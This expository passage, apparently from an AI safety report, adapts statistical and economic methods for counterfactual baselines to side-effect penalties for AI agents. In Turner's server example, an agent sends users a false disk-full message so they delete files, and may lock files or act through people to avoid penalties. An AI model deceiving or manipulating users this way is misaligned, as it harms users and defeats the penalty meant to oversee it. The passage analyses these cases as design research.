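Program evaluators usually deal with chance by estimating averages, which have the same limitation as the middle row of the table. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) gives the example of a website that randomly shows people an old or a new version of a page. Half of each group clicks, so the average effect is zero. The table shows the possibilities consistent with that result, per 100 users, where h is the number who would have clicked on the old version but not on the new one.

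| | Clicks on the new version | Doesn't click on the new version | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Clicks on the old version | 50 − h | h | 50 |
| Doesn't click on the old version | h | 50 − h | 50 |
| Total | 50 | 50 | 100 |

The trial gives only the totals, which are consistent with both h = 0, where the change affects nobody, and h = 50, where it makes the outcome better for half of the users and worse for the other half. Adding users would make the totals more precise but would not narrow the range of possible h, because no user counts toward both a row total and a column total.

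Knowing more about the users does narrow it. Let p₀ and p₁ be the shares of a group that do well under the old and new versions. Kallus proves that the tightest possible limits are

average of max(p₀ − p₁, 0) ≤ share harmed ≤ average of min(p₀, 1 − p₁)

where both averages run over groups of similar users. Suppose half of the users are regulars, whose click rate falls from 90% to 80%, and half are newcomers, whose rate rises from 10% to 20%. The overall rate is still 50% under both versions. But the change must have harmed at least 5% of all users, since a tenth of the regulars stopped clicking, and it can have harmed at most 15%. The limits meet only if, in every group, one of the two versions leads to the same outcome for everyone.

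### What a shared seed adds

A simulator can fill in the middle of the table. *Realizing Common Random Numbers* (Buffalo, Pearson and Klein, 2026) explains how to do this in epidemic models. For each possible infection, the program draws a random number U between 0 and 1, and the infection happens if U is below the risk. Suppose a vaccine cuts the risk from 0.3 to 0.1. If U is below 0.1, the person gets infected either way. If U is between 0.1 and 0.3, the vaccine prevents the infection, and if U is higher, the person stays healthy either way. When the program uses the same U with and without the vaccine, the vaccine protects 20% of people and harms nobody. With separate draws, 0.1 × 0.7 = 7% of people would seem to have caught the disease because of the vaccine.

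A shared seed also gives more precise averages. The variance of the difference between two runs is

Var(Y₁ − Y₀) = Var(Y₁) + Var(Y₀) − 2 Cov(Y₁, Y₀)

For one person in this example, the variance is 0.09 + 0.21 = 0.30 with separate draws and 0.16 with a shared draw, so the modeler needs about half as many runs with a shared draw for the same precision.

Reusing the seed isn't enough to keep two simulated worlds matched, because most programs take random numbers in order from a single sequence. Buffalo and colleagues describe a placebo vaccine that has no effect, but the program still draws a random number to check whether it worked. That extra draw shifts all the later ones, so the two worlds drift apart. Their solution is to calculate each random number from the seed and a label for the event, such as "person 4 meets person 9 on day 12". Klein, Abeysuriya and colleagues matched draws by a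 related method in *Noise-free comparison of stochastic agent-based simulations using common random numbers* (2024), and for some uses needed less than a tenth as many runs. The same problem can affect a penalty for an AI agent. If moving uses up a random number and a noop doesn't, the agent is penalized for differences caused by the shift in later draws.

A simulator can rerun a town with the same luck, which nobody can do with a real town, but its answer about individuals depends on how someone programmed it. Another modeler could write that unvaccinated people get infected if U is below 0.3, and vaccinated people if U is above 0.9. The risks are still 0.3 and 0.1, so every trial would fit both programs equally well. But in the new program, the vaccine infects 10% of people, all of whom would otherwise have stayed healthy. *Counterfactually Guided Off-policy Transfer in Clinical Settings*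 (2020) points out that several causal models can fit the same observations and still disagree about counterfactuals. Choosing between the two programs requires knowledge of how vaccines work, which outcome data alone do not provide.

### Should harm that nobody can observe affect decisions?

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) argue in *Counterfactual harm* that AI systems should take such harm into account. They imagine a disease that kills half of untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and does nothing for the rest, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% survive. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills 20%, so 80% also survive. But half of the patients whom treatment 2 kills would have survived without it. Richens and colleagues say doctors prefer treatment 1 because it never harms anyone.

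They define the harm of an action as the expected loss compared with a default action:

h = E[max(0, U(default) − U(actual))]

where U is how well off the person is. The harm is 0 for treatment 1 and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 for treatment 2. An agent that is averse to harm maximizes U − λh, where λ sets how much extra weight harm gets. This has the same form as a side-effect penalty that counts only losses, with the default action as the baseline and λ in place of β.

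Measuring h is difficult. A trial of either treatment would find that 50% of patients survive without it and 80% survive with it, so by Kallus's limits, either could be harming anywhere from 0 to 20% of patients. Richens and colleagues can tell the two treatments apart because they assume a causal model of each.

Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, call basing treatment decisions on such unobservable comparisons "dangerously misguided". Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, contrast these comparisons with a definition of harm that a trial can check, under which a treatment is harmful if patients with the same known characteristics do worse on average with it than without it. They point out that a policy that minimizes deaths will generally save more lives than one that must also limit unobservable harm.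 No patient could find out whether they were among those harmed, so nobody could check from outcomes whether the second policy had limited that harm.

Gelman and Mikhaeil illustrate the problem with Russian roulette. A player must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7. Suppose a rule counts a life saved by choosing the safer gun half as much as a life saved by choosing the deadlier one. If the two guns' outcomes are independent, the probability that only the deadlier gun would kill the player is 6/7 × 1/6 = 6/42, and the probability that only the safer gun would is 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42. Half of 6/42 is less than 5/42, so the rule picks the deadlier gun.

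Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, reply that the weights are wrong for roulette but can be reasonable elsewhere. They apply the same numbers to a judge deciding whether to require cash bail. Bail prevents slightly more rearrests than it causes, but the judge may give more weight to the harm of state coercion. They also prove that such preferences satisfy the usual axioms of rational choice if the axioms apply to all potential outcomes together, not just to the one that occurs.

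This defends the logic of the approach but does not solve the measurement problem. If the same random draw decided the outcome for both guns, as with a shared seed, the safer gun would save a player with probability 1/42 and never kill a player who would have survived the other. The same rule would then favor the safer gun. The recommendation therefore depends on how the two outcomes are linked, which no trial can measure. Koch and colleagues note that the expected value can be determined from data only for additive utilities, which are sums of separate terms for each potential outcome.

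Sawant and Stensrud raise a different objection in *Counterfactual Harm* (2025). In their invented tuberculosis example, strong antibiotics leave at least half of patients better off than no treatment, and weak antibiotics leave at least half better off than strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds would do worse on weak antibiotics than with no treatment. A doctor who always switches when at least as many patients gain as lose could therefore end up choosing weak antibiotics, even though they do worse than no treatment. The comparisons form a circle because the baseline changes each time. If the doctor scored every option against the same default, as Richens and colleagues do, the scores could not form a circle.

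One practical response is to try several assumptions. Li, Wu and Shi (2026), in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, subtract a multiple of the estimated harm rate from the agent's reward. The rate depends on the correlation between a person's two potential outcomes, which data can't reveal, so they recommend varying it. If a treatment raises an outcome by 1 on average, and both potential outcomes follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2, their formula gives a harm rate of 36% at a correlation of 0 and 13% at 0.9. If the agent behaves well across that whole range, its designer doesn't need to know the true correlation.

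The same limit applies to an AI system's own beliefs about harm. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) shows that someone who observes only a system's actions and their results can bound how much harm the system expects to cause but can't determine the exact amount.

### When the treatment reaches the comparison group

Chance would make the baseline uncertain even if nobody reacted to the agent. But people also react to what it does, and their reactions can affect the comparison group. For example, an AI tool might write job applications in towns with 100 applicants and 40 vacancies each. The table gives invented figures for the share of applicants who find work.

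| Who has the tool | Applicants with it | Applicants without it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody | | 40% |
| Half of the applicants | 50% | 30% |
| Everybody | 40% | |

A trial that gave the tool to a random half of the applicants in each town would find a benefit of 20 percentage points, even though the tool creates no jobs. Half of that gap comes from the other applicants' losses, and if everybody had the tool, nobody would gain. The trial's estimate is wrong because it is valid only if there are no spillovers.

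Economists often deal with spillovers by randomizing whole groups, such as towns, schools or markets. Comparing towns where everybody has the tool with towns where nobody does gives the correct effect of zero, as long as few people apply for jobs in other towns. Economists can also vary the share of people treated in each town, which lets them use the middle row to measure the gain to users (50% against 40%) separately from the loss to others (30% against 40%).

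The price is precision, because people in the same town share the same luck. If a study has n people in groups of m, and outcomes within a group have a correlation of ρ, the study is about as informative as one with

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

independent people. With 40 towns of 100 applicants and a correlation of 0.05, the 4,000 applicants are worth about 670.

If the groups are not separate, economists can use an exposure mapping, a rule that reduces everyone's treatments to the few facts that matter for one person's outcome. A town of 100 applicants has 2¹⁰⁰ ways to hand out the tool, and in principle each could lead to a different outcome for a given applicant. The table assumes that an applicant's outcome depends only on whether they have the tool and what share of the town does. If close friends share job leads, that mapping is too simple and the estimates may be wrong.

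Side-effect penalties have the same problem when many copies of an agent run at once. A baseline in which one copy does nothing shows what that copy adds, given all the others, but not what the world would be like without any of them.

### Adjusting for something the treatment changed

Adjusting for a variable that the treatment has changed hides part of the effect, as adjusting for hematocrit did with the dialysis drug. *How Can Economists Measure Policy Impacts When Key Variables Change?* (Butts, 2026) gives the example of job training, where comparing only people with the same skills leaves out the program's benefit from improving skills.

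The error can even reverse the sign of the estimated effect. Suppose half of all people are talented, and anyone who is talented or trained is skilled. Pay is $2,000 a month, plus $300 for skill and $400 for talent. Trained people earn $2,500 on average and untrained people $2,350, so training adds $150. Among skilled people, however, the untrained are all talented and earn $2,700, while the trained still average $2,500. Training now seems to lower pay by $200 a month, because this comparison leaves out every untrained person without talent.

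Butts and two colleagues developed a method that splits a policy's total effect into a direct part and an indirect part, which works through variables the policy changed. When they applied it to China's entry into the World Trade Organization, about half of the effect was indirect. People's reactions to an AI agent are a variable of this kind, and a designer has to decide whether the penalty should include them.

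### Is the agent responsible for what people do?

In 2018, Turner argued that either choice causes problems. Suppose the server agent deletes 5 files and sends users a false message that the disk is almost full, so they delete 30 more.

| Files on day 5 | Users behave as usual | Users react to the message |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent deletes nothing | 150 | 120 |
| Agent deletes 5 files | 145 | 115 |

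If the baseline is a world with no agent and no message, the agent's effect is 115 − 150 = −35 files. An agent with this penalty has a reason to restrain people, for example by sending the message and then locking the files so nobody can delete them. Turner called this tendency "clinginess".

Turner's alternative was a baseline in which the agent does nothing but people act as if they had seen it carry out its plan. The effect is then 115 − 120 = −5, and the agent has no reason to lock the files. But if the agent gets a reward for free disk space, it can persuade users to delete any number of files without incurring a penalty.

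This version also fails when people can react only because of something the agent did. If the agent moves a vase within a person's reach and the person breaks it, the agent gets the blame for that person's choice, because in the baseline nobody moved the vase and it stayed intact. Turner therefore started a new comparison of the two worlds at each step, as the stepwise baseline does, so that people in both worlds respond to what has happened so far. That removes the blame but still lets the agent act through people. Turner doubted that a short formula could distinguish forcing someone at gunpoint to break a vase from doing something that leads a person to break one by choice.

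One reply was that penalizing an agent for people's reactions need not lead it to restrain them, because restraining people is itself a large effect. The agent might just avoid influencing them, which would be a good result. Its choice depends on the deviation measure. A measure that counts only files favors locking them, but one that includes what users can do would penalize the lock.

The same reply suggested that the real choice is between manipulation and offsetting. The initial inaction baseline counts everything people do because of the agent, so the agent can't avoid the penalty by acting through them, but it may want to undo its own work. In an extreme case, if an agent deflects an asteroid that would have killed everybody, all later human activity departs from the baseline, and the agent has a reason to end it. The reply raised the possibility of combining the two baselines but did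 not say how.

A designer could also measure the two kinds of effect separately. *Path-specific harm decomposition* (2026) does this for the share of people harmed, by bounding how much of the harm is direct and how much passes through an intermediate variable. In the server example, the penalty could weight the 5 files differently from the 30. But a single weight for all reactions would treat a lie and a useful warning alike.

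An evaluator could also compare the agent's message with an honest one. Suppose an accurate report on the disk would have led users to delete 10 files. The baseline would then be 140 files, and the agent's effect would be 115 − 140 = −25. This includes the agent's own 5 deletions and the 20 that users made only because the message was false. The evaluator would still have to decide what an honest message contains, and an agent could mislead people with statements that are all true.

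## Testing a baseline that cannot be observed

Nobody can check an estimated baseline against the real one, but when a program has been through a randomized trial, the control group shows roughly what would have happened without the program. Economists can therefore estimate the baseline by another method, without using the control group, and compare their estimate with that group's outcomes.

LaLonde (1986), in *Evaluating the Econometric Evaluations of Training Programs with Experimental Data*, did this with the National Supported Work Demonstration. In the mid-1970s, this US program gave jobs lasting 9 to 18 months to women on welfare, former drug addicts, former offenders and high school dropouts. It assigned places to qualified applicants at random. In the trial, the program raised women's earnings in 1979 by $851 and men's earnings in 1978 by $886, though the estimate for men has a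 standard error of $476.

LaLonde then replaced the control group with people from two national surveys, the Panel Study of Income Dynamics (PSID) and the Current Population Survey (CPS), and applied the usual methods. The table gives some of his estimates in 1982 dollars.

| Comparison group | No adjustment | Adjusted for age, schooling and race | Difference-in-differences | Adjusted for everything recorded |
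| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Men: trial's control group | 886 | 798 | 847 | 662 |
| Men: PSID | −15,578 | −8,067 | 425 | −1,228 |
| Men: CPS | −8,870 | −4,416 | 1,714 | −805 |
| Women: trial's control group | 851 | 861 | 833 | 854 |
| Women: PSID | −3,357 | −2,143 | 3,097 | 2,097 |
| Women: CPS | −3,363 | −2,650 | 3,578 | 1,041 |

The choice of method hardly matters when the comparison group is the trial's control group, but it can change the sign of the estimated effect when the comparison group comes from the surveys. The men in the PSID had earned $19,056 on average in 1975, compared with $3,066 for the trainees, and no adjustment reliably corrected for such a difference.

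LaLonde also tried smaller groups that looked more like the trainees. One consisted of 118 women from the PSID who had been on welfare in 1975 and were not working when surveyed in 1976. Their 1975 earnings were within $100 of the trainees', and every method gave an effect of about $3,000. That was more than $2,000 too high, but an economist without the trial would have had good reason to trust it. Earnings for women in the trial's control group rose from $877 in 1975 to $3,819 in 1979, while earnings for the PSID women rose from $937 to only $1,602. The PSID women were also older, about 41 on average against 33 for the trainees, and had not applied for a job program, which may be why their earnings grew so little.

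A comparison group could also fail such a test and still give an accurate estimate. One produced an estimated effect of $870, only $19 from the trial's result, even though its 1975 earnings differed from the trainees' by about $1,500 after adjustment. LaLonde thought few economists would have reported that estimate.

### Forty years of better methods

Imbens and Xu (2024), in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*, conclude that newer methods can sometimes reproduce a trial's results. They reanalyzed data on a subset of LaLonde's men whose 1974 earnings are also on record. For these men, the trial gives an effect of $1,794.

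With men from the CPS as the comparison group, all the newer methods gave a positive effect, and several estimates were close to $1,794. With men from the PSID, the estimates ranged from $4 to $2,420. Imbens and Xu then dropped men who had no close counterpart in the other group. This brought the estimates closer together, but those using the PSID were negative, while the trial's estimate for the remaining men was +$306. The margins of error are wide enough that this gap could be due to chance.

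Agreement between methods is weak evidence that they are right, because they all assume that, among people with the same recorded characteristics, joining the program was as good as random. If joining also depended on a trait that no survey recorded, such as perseverance, every method can make the same mistake.

Even the success with the CPS came partly from errors cancelling out. When Imbens and Xu estimated effects for men with particular characteristics, the estimates ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102 using the CPS comparison and from −$236 to $3,817 using the trial.

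### Did the groups move together before?

Without a trial to compare with, economists look for signs of trouble in the data they have. They usually start with the periods before treatment. For each period s, they calculate

βₛ = (treated group's change from period 0 to s) − (comparison group's change from period 0 to s)

where period 0 is the last one before treatment. If the groups were on parallel trends, β should be close to zero in every earlier period. The table does this for the server with the agent, using three of the comparison servers from the section on single cases. The true effect on day 5 is −25 files.

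| Comparison server | β on day −2 | β on day −1 | β on day 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P, which grows by 10 files a day throughout | 0 | 0 | −25 |
| R, which does not grow | −20 | −10 | +25 |
| T, whose users finish uploading an archive on day 0 | 0 | 0 | +25 |

The check correctly rejects R. But T passes as easily as P, because nothing in its past shows that the uploads are about to end. The documentation for did, a software package for difference-in-differences, warns that parallel trends before treatment do not establish parallel trends afterwards.

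Economists usually plot these values, and Roth (2024) notes that such a plot is more convincing if the line bends or jumps near the treatment date. If two groups have been drifting apart at a steady rate, that drift cannot explain a sudden jump, although another event on the same date could.

### Effects that should be zero

An evaluator can also pretend that the treatment began earlier, using only data from before the real start date. Any effect that appears at this placebo date is an error. Suppose the owner of the server has a year of records, repeats the analysis for 20 earlier dates, and finds errors of up to 8 files in either direction. An estimated effect of −25 files at the real start date would then be larger than any of these errors, while an estimate of −5 would be within their range.

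The real date was rarely chosen at random, which weakens this check. If the owner installed the agent because a bad software release had filled the disk, testing the method on 20 dates from quiet months provides little evidence of how well it works for that week. The evaluator should include some dates from earlier emergencies as placebos.

A placebo outcome is an outcome the treatment cannot have affected. LaLonde used earnings in 1975, before the men in his sample had entered the program. Adjusting for age, schooling and race, he estimated an "effect" of −$7,624 with a comparison group from the PSID and −$4,654 with one from the CPS, but only −$21 with the trial's control group.

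Imbens and Xu repeated this check with the newer methods, all of which produced large negative estimates of the effect on 1975 earnings. The CPS group failed too, even though it had given roughly the right answer for 1978. Imbens and Xu had to leave 1975 earnings and employment out of the adjustment to run the check, so including them may fix the problem. Failing the placebo check therefore removes a reason to trust the main estimate but doesn't prove it wrong.

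Some comparisons pass the placebo test. Imbens and Xu also reanalyzed a survey of Massachusetts lottery players to study how the size of a prize affected later earnings. The survey had six years of earnings from before the lottery, so they could adjust for some years and use another as the placebo.

For the server, a placebo outcome could be the number of files in a folder that the agent has no permission to open. If that folder seems to lose files when the agent arrives, something else must be different about the server. The folder has to be one that the suspected problem would also affect, because a folder that nobody uses would pass whether or not the problem existed.

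### Predicting days that have already happened

A baseline may fit the past well only because it was adjusted to do so. The evaluator can check this by building the baseline without the last periods before treatment, then seeing how well it predicts them.

Suppose the treated server had 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 files on days −4 to 0, and a comparison server, U, had 60, 70, 80, 80 and 80. An evaluator who used only days −4 to −2 would think U was a perfect match. But on days −1 and 0, which were held back for testing, U is 10 and then 20 files too low, which rules it out. The mix of two-thirds P and one-third Q from the earlier section predicts the treated server's count exactly on both days.

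The evaluator should hold back about as many days as the effect estimate will cover, since a method that predicts tomorrow well may predict next month badly. If the evaluator tries 50 comparison groups and keeps the one that best predicts the held-back days, those days are no longer a fair test. Server T would also pass this check.

### Leaving out one comparison unit at a time

The last of these checks shows whether a result depends on a single comparison unit. The evaluator removes one, recalculates the weights, and repeats this for each of the others. With the original pool of P, Q and R, synthetic control gives:

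| Server left out | Weights | Baseline on day 5 | Estimated effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 67% P, 33% Q | 150 | −25 |
| R | 67% P, 33% Q | 150 | −25 |
| Q | 38% P, 62% R | 111 | +14 |
| P | 100% R | 100 | +25 |

A reader who saw only the last column would probably dismiss the result, although −25 is correct. The pool without Q no longer fits the past, since it gives about 85, 89 and 92 files where the real server had 80, 90 and 100. The pool without P fits even worse. The evaluator should therefore check the fit as well as the effect each time. If the effect changes but the fit stays good, the evaluator has no grounds for preferring the first baseline.

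This check is most useful when evaluators have a specific reason to suspect one unit, such as Nevada in the study of California's tobacco program. It does not help if the same problem affects every unit, as it would if P, Q and R all had agents of their own.

### Why a passed trend test can mislead

Passing a trend test may only mean that the data were too noisy to show a difference in trends. In *Pretest with Caution*, Roth (2022) searched three leading economics journals from 2014 to mid-2018 and found 70 papers with trend plots. He could reanalyze 12 of them, and none stated how large a difference its data could rule out.

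Roth calculated what would happen in each study if the treated and comparison groups were drifting apart at a steady rate. Even a drift that the test would catch 80% of the time would often bias the result by about as much as the study's reported effect, and sometimes by more. With a drift that the test would catch half the time, the 95% confidence interval in the worst case contained the true effect only 24% of the time.

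Suppose a study has one estimate from before treatment and one from after, both equally precise, and the treatment does nothing. A steady drift moves the two estimates equally far from zero in opposite directions. If a test of the earlier estimate detects the drift half the time, the later estimate is also statistically significant half the time. The useless treatment then appears to work, or to do harm, ten times as often as the 5% the researcher expects.

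Reporting only the studies that pass the test can make this worse. Suppose the gap between two servers grows by 4 files a week for reasons unrelated to the agent, and the agent has no effect. Relative to week 0, the last week before the agent arrives, the expected gap is −4 files in week −1 and +4 in week 1. On average across all such studies, the agent therefore seems to add 4 files in week 1.

In some studies, chance brings the week −1 figure to exactly zero, so the trends look perfectly parallel. The week −1 and week 1 figures both subtract the gap in week 0, so an unusually small gap that week raises both. If chance affects every week equally, about half of the 4-file error in the week −1 figure comes from week 0, and that half also raises the week 1 figure by 2 files. These studies look the most trustworthy, but they report an average effect of +6 files.

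In Roth's calculations, this selection added to the bias from the drift in most of the 12 papers. For a drift that the test would catch half the time, it increased the bias in the average effect by as much as 48%, and the bias in the effect in the first period after treatment by as much as 103%.

Journals that require studies to pass the test may still do some good, since this keeps out some badly biased studies. Roth shows that the overall effect can be good or bad, depending on how well the test detects drift. A longer history makes a steady drift easier to detect, but helps little if the problem starts shortly before treatment. At a minimum, evaluators should report how large a drift their test would probably have missed.

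### How wrong would the baseline have to be?

Rambachan and Roth (2023), in *A More Credible Approach to Parallel Trends*, replace the pass-or-fail test with a measure of how much error a result can withstand. They write each estimate as

βₜ = τₜ + δₜ

where τ is the true effect and δ is the error from trends that were not parallel. Before treatment τ is zero, so the estimates from that time show how large δ has been. The evaluator then assumes that the error after treatment is at most M̄ times the largest error before it, and raises M̄ until the result could be zero.

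Suppose one of two support desks gets an AI tool. Before that, the gap between the desks in problems solved per day never changed by more than 2 from one month to the next. In the first month with the tool, the gap changes by 5. If it would have changed by at most M̄ times the earlier maximum of 2 without the tool, the effect lies between 5 − 2M̄ and 5 + 2M̄ problems a day.

| M̄ | Possible effect |
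| --- | --- |
| 0 (exactly parallel trends) | 5 |
| 1 (errors as large as before) | 3 to 7 |
| 2 | 1 to 9 |
| 2.5 | 0 to 10 |

The result breaks down at an M̄ of 2.5. A skeptic would have to argue that something that month had at least two and a half times the impact of anything in the earlier months. Sampling error lowers the threshold. If the confidence interval around the 5 runs from 3 to 7, the result breaks down at about 1.5, and the full method also allows for uncertainty about the earlier errors. Later effects are less secure because the gap could drift by another 2M̄ in the second month.

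If the evaluator is worried about a slow trend rather than sudden shocks, they can instead assume a limit on how much the trend's slope could change. Suppose the gap had been growing steadily by 1 problem a day each month. If that continued, it would explain 1 of the 5, leaving an effect of 4. If the slope could change by up to 0.5, the effect would lie between 3.5 and 4.5.

*How Far Can Parallel Trends Bend Before DiD Breaks?* (Mendez, 2026) applies both versions to the 2014 Medicaid expansion. The data cover health insurance among low-income adults without children in 38 states, 22 of which expanded the program that year. The estimated gain in coverage is 6.18 percentage points, and the result breaks down at an M̄ between 1.5 and 2. That seems fairly robust, though a shock twice as large as any in the previous few years is conceivable. Many published results are less robust. *What To Do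 (and Not to Do) with Causal Panel Analysis* (2023) reanalyzed studies in political science and found that only a small minority were highly robust to violations of parallel trends.

The method uses past errors to judge how large errors can get, so it can be badly wrong when the history is short or unusually quiet. Server T matched the treated server exactly on all three earlier days, so the largest past error is zero, and so is any multiple of it. The incorrect estimate of +25 files would therefore never break down, however large an M̄ the evaluator tried.

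### Running the do-nothing policy twice

The early side-effect experiments did not test their baselines in these ways. Most used perfect models of small worlds, so the baselines needed no testing. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues had agents learn the effect of a noop from experience, but they tested the baseline only indirectly, by comparing how the agents behaved. Designers who want to use a baseline outside small, perfectly modeled worlds would need something closer to the economists' checks. The adaptations to agents below are inferences from those checks, except where a source is named.

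The simplest test is to run the do-nothing policy twice and compare the results. If both runs use the same random seed, the difference should be exactly zero, and any other result points to a fault in the program, such as random draws that no longer match between runs. With different seeds, the difference shows how much the world varies by itself. Suppose a designer simulates five days on the server 100 times without the agent, and 95% of pairs of runs end within 12 files of each other. A difference of 25 files between a run with the agent and a separate run without it is then probably an effect of the agent, while a difference of 5 could easily be chance.

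Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) show in *Compared to What?* that this check can be too lenient. They studied a common bias test for language models, which changes one detail in a prompt and counts how often the answer changes. On 919 medical exam questions where the patient's gender should not matter, swapping the gender changed a small model's answer 14.9% of the time. Rewording a similar amount of text without changing its meaning changed the answer 14.1% of the time. Most of the apparent sensitivity to gender was therefore probably sensitivity to any edit.

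Yang and colleagues then revisited MedPerturb, a dataset that earlier researchers had used to argue that gender and writing style influence models' medical decisions. It has 100 patient descriptions, each with three yes-or-no questions about care. They made four kinds of edit: swapping the patient's gender, removing it, adding uncertain language and adding colorful language. With three questions, two models and five measures of change, that made 120 tests against the paraphrases. After correction for the number of tests, only 5 were significant, all for colorful language on the smaller model.

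They also sampled answers to the unchanged prompt repeatedly to measure how much the answers vary without any edit. In 14 of the 24 combinations of edit, question and model, the answers changed by more than this, but in 12 of those 14 the change could not be distinguished from the effect of a paraphrase.

To check that the method could detect a real effect, Yang and colleagues swapped the patient's gender and asked whether the patient was male. The two models changed their answers 87% and 96% of the time. Adding one year to the patient's age had almost no effect on the answer, as it should.

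The other 115 of the 120 edits may still have had an effect. One hundred descriptions are too few to detect small effects, and a paraphrase can slightly change the medical meaning, which makes the baseline too high. On the 919 exam questions, a larger model changed its answers more often after a gender swap (7.4%) than after a paraphrase (6.0%). In a set of 4,472 short biographies, the same approach found clear evidence that models were less likely to identify a person as a professor, rather than a nurse, after an edit made the person female.

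For an agent, the equivalent of a paraphrase would be an action of similar size that should not matter, such as creating a temporary file and deleting it. If this action changes the simulated server as much as the agent's real work does, the measure mostly reflects the disturbance that any action causes.

### Predicting weeks without the agent

An operator can test a simulator against periods when the agent was off. Suppose the operator of the server switches the agent off in ten randomly chosen weeks, and the simulator predicts the number of files at the end of each. If the predictions are 6 files too high on average, the operator can subtract 6 from later baselines. If the corrected predictions still miss by up to 15 files in either direction, the operator cannot use the simulator to detect a 5-file effect in a single week.

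The weeks when the agent is switched off should be chosen at random. An operator free to choose them would probably pick quiet weeks, which would make the simulator look better than it is. The operator also has to predict each week's outcome before seeing it, or at least keep those weeks out of the data used to build the simulator.

Such a week tests only some baselines, because it starts from a server on which the agent has already worked, perhaps with a scheduled job still waiting to run. It shows whether the simulator can predict an inaction rollout from that state. To learn what the server would be like if the agent had never arrived, the operator needs predictions for servers that have never had an agent. Users may also behave differently if they know the agent will soon be back, much as METR's developers put off tasks until they could use AI.

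### How errors grow with the length of a rollout

A simulator that is accurate over one day can be useless over a month, and how fast its accuracy declines depends on the kind of error. The table gives three invented cases, each starting from 100 files.

| Error in the simulator | Typical error after 5 days | After 30 days |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adds 1 file too many each day | 5 files | 30 files |
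| Misses each day's change by about 4 files, at random | 9 files | 22 files |
| Assumes growth of 6% a day when it is really 5% | 6 files | 142 files |

The random errors partly cancel, so their total grows with the square root of the number of days, but the error in the growth rate compounds. After five days the three simulators look about equally good, so a designer who tested only short rollouts would not notice the last one's compounding error.

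To measure this growth, the designer can start the simulator from many recorded days without the agent, run it for a month each time, and compare each simulated day with the record. A plot of the average error against the length of the rollout shows when the error becomes as large as the effects that matter. After 25 days, the simulator that adds a file a day would be off by 25 files, so the designer could not tell a 25-file loss from simulator error. A longer rollout catches more delayed harm (see the section on delayed effects), but beyond some length the extra days mostly add error.

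Some errors matter less than such a plot suggests. Many penalties compare two simulated futures, and a simulator that adds one file too many each day adds it to both, so the difference between them is still correct. An error in the growth rate does not cancel. If the agent deletes 25 files and the number of files grows by 5% a day, the gap is 108 files after 30 days, but a simulator that assumes 6% would put it at 144. Errors about how the server responds to the agent do not cancel either, since they affect only one of the futures. The designer cannot find those errors using records from days without the agent, and so also needs to test predictions of what happens after the agent acts.

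### Scoring counterfactuals against true ones

In a simulation, a researcher can calculate the true counterfactual and use it to score methods that lack access to it. *Should I Have Expressed a Different Intent?* (Farzaneh, D'Oro and Simeone, 2026) does this for an agent that manages a mobile network. An operator writes a request in plain language, a language model turns it into settings for a 5G base station, and the network runs for 5 to 10 seconds. The agent then reports on speeds and delays. The operator may want to know what would have happened with a different request.

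Farzaneh and colleagues had GPT-4 write all the requests, in 300 pairs. Each pair had an original request and an altered version, such as one with more users or a different way of sharing capacity among them. A detailed network emulator stood in for the real world. Rerunning it with the altered request and the same random seed gave the true counterfactual.

Their method first infers the hidden conditions, such as how the signal was varying, from what happened under the original request. It then replays the episode with the altered request in a simpler simulator under those conditions, reusing the random draws used to generate the language model's words. They compared this with two methods that ignored the original episode. In each of 100 test cases, GPT-4 chose which of the three reports best matched the true one. The table shows the results.

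| Method | Average error in speed | Average error in delay | Chosen as best match |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay in the simple simulator, with inferred conditions | 0.15 | 0.35 | 92% |
| Fresh run of the detailed emulator | 0.28 | 0.52 | 8% |
| Fresh run of the simple simulator | 0.33 | 0.60 | 0% |

Although the detailed emulator was a perfect copy of the "real" network, a fresh run of it did worse than the replay in a cruder simulator. For this question, reproducing the chance events of the original episode mattered more than having an exact model. A designer who wants to ask such questions later should therefore record the random draws behind an agent's choices and as much as possible about the conditions at the time.

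The simple simulator's accuracy still mattered. When Farzaneh and colleagues made it more realistic in four steps, errors fell at each step, and fell most in the early steps. Some error remained even when the simulator worked exactly like the emulator, because the method still had to estimate the hidden conditions.

They also produced sets of possible reports, with a guarantee that a set will contain an acceptable one at least as often as the operator requires. To calibrate the sets, they needed 150 cases with known true counterfactuals. An operator of a real network has no such cases, and would have to calibrate on an emulator and hope that the guarantee still holds on the real network.

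The test was also easier than most real ones. The simple simulator was a stripped-down version of the program that stood in for reality, so the two had much the same structure. Each episode involved one set of choices over a few seconds. The experiment varied the simulator's realism but not how far ahead it had to predict, and the simulated users did not change their behavior in response to the agent.

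## Preventing the baseline from being gamed

The tests in the previous section are designed to catch honest mistakes, and they work less well when the people who build the baseline gain from a favorable one. Suppose a company earns a fee for every file its agent saves, and ten ways of building the baseline would all pass those tests. Each baseline has its own random error, with a standard deviation of 8 files. If the company picks one before seeing the results, the error is zero on average. If it tries all ten and keeps the one that pays most, it hasn't falsified anything, but the error averages about 12 files in its favor.

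Publishing the method in advance would prevent this, but a company can also change the data. Most baselines use data on past behavior, so anyone who expects to be measured has a reason to behave differently beforehand.

### Why a saving can cost money later

Suppose an electricity supplier pays a factory p for every unit by which its use falls below the previous month's, and charges it p for every unit above. If uₜ is the factory's use in month t, it receives

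p(uₜ₋₁ − uₜ)

If the factory saves one unit this month and then goes back to normal, it earns p now. But next month's baseline is one unit lower, so the factory loses p then. Let δ be the value today of a dollar next month. The saving is worth

p − δp = p(1 − δ)

With δ at 0.95, that is 5% of p. If p is $100, the factory gains $100 now and later loses $100, which is worth $95 today. So it will make only savings that cost it less than $5, even though the supplier advertised $100. Economists call this the ratchet effect.

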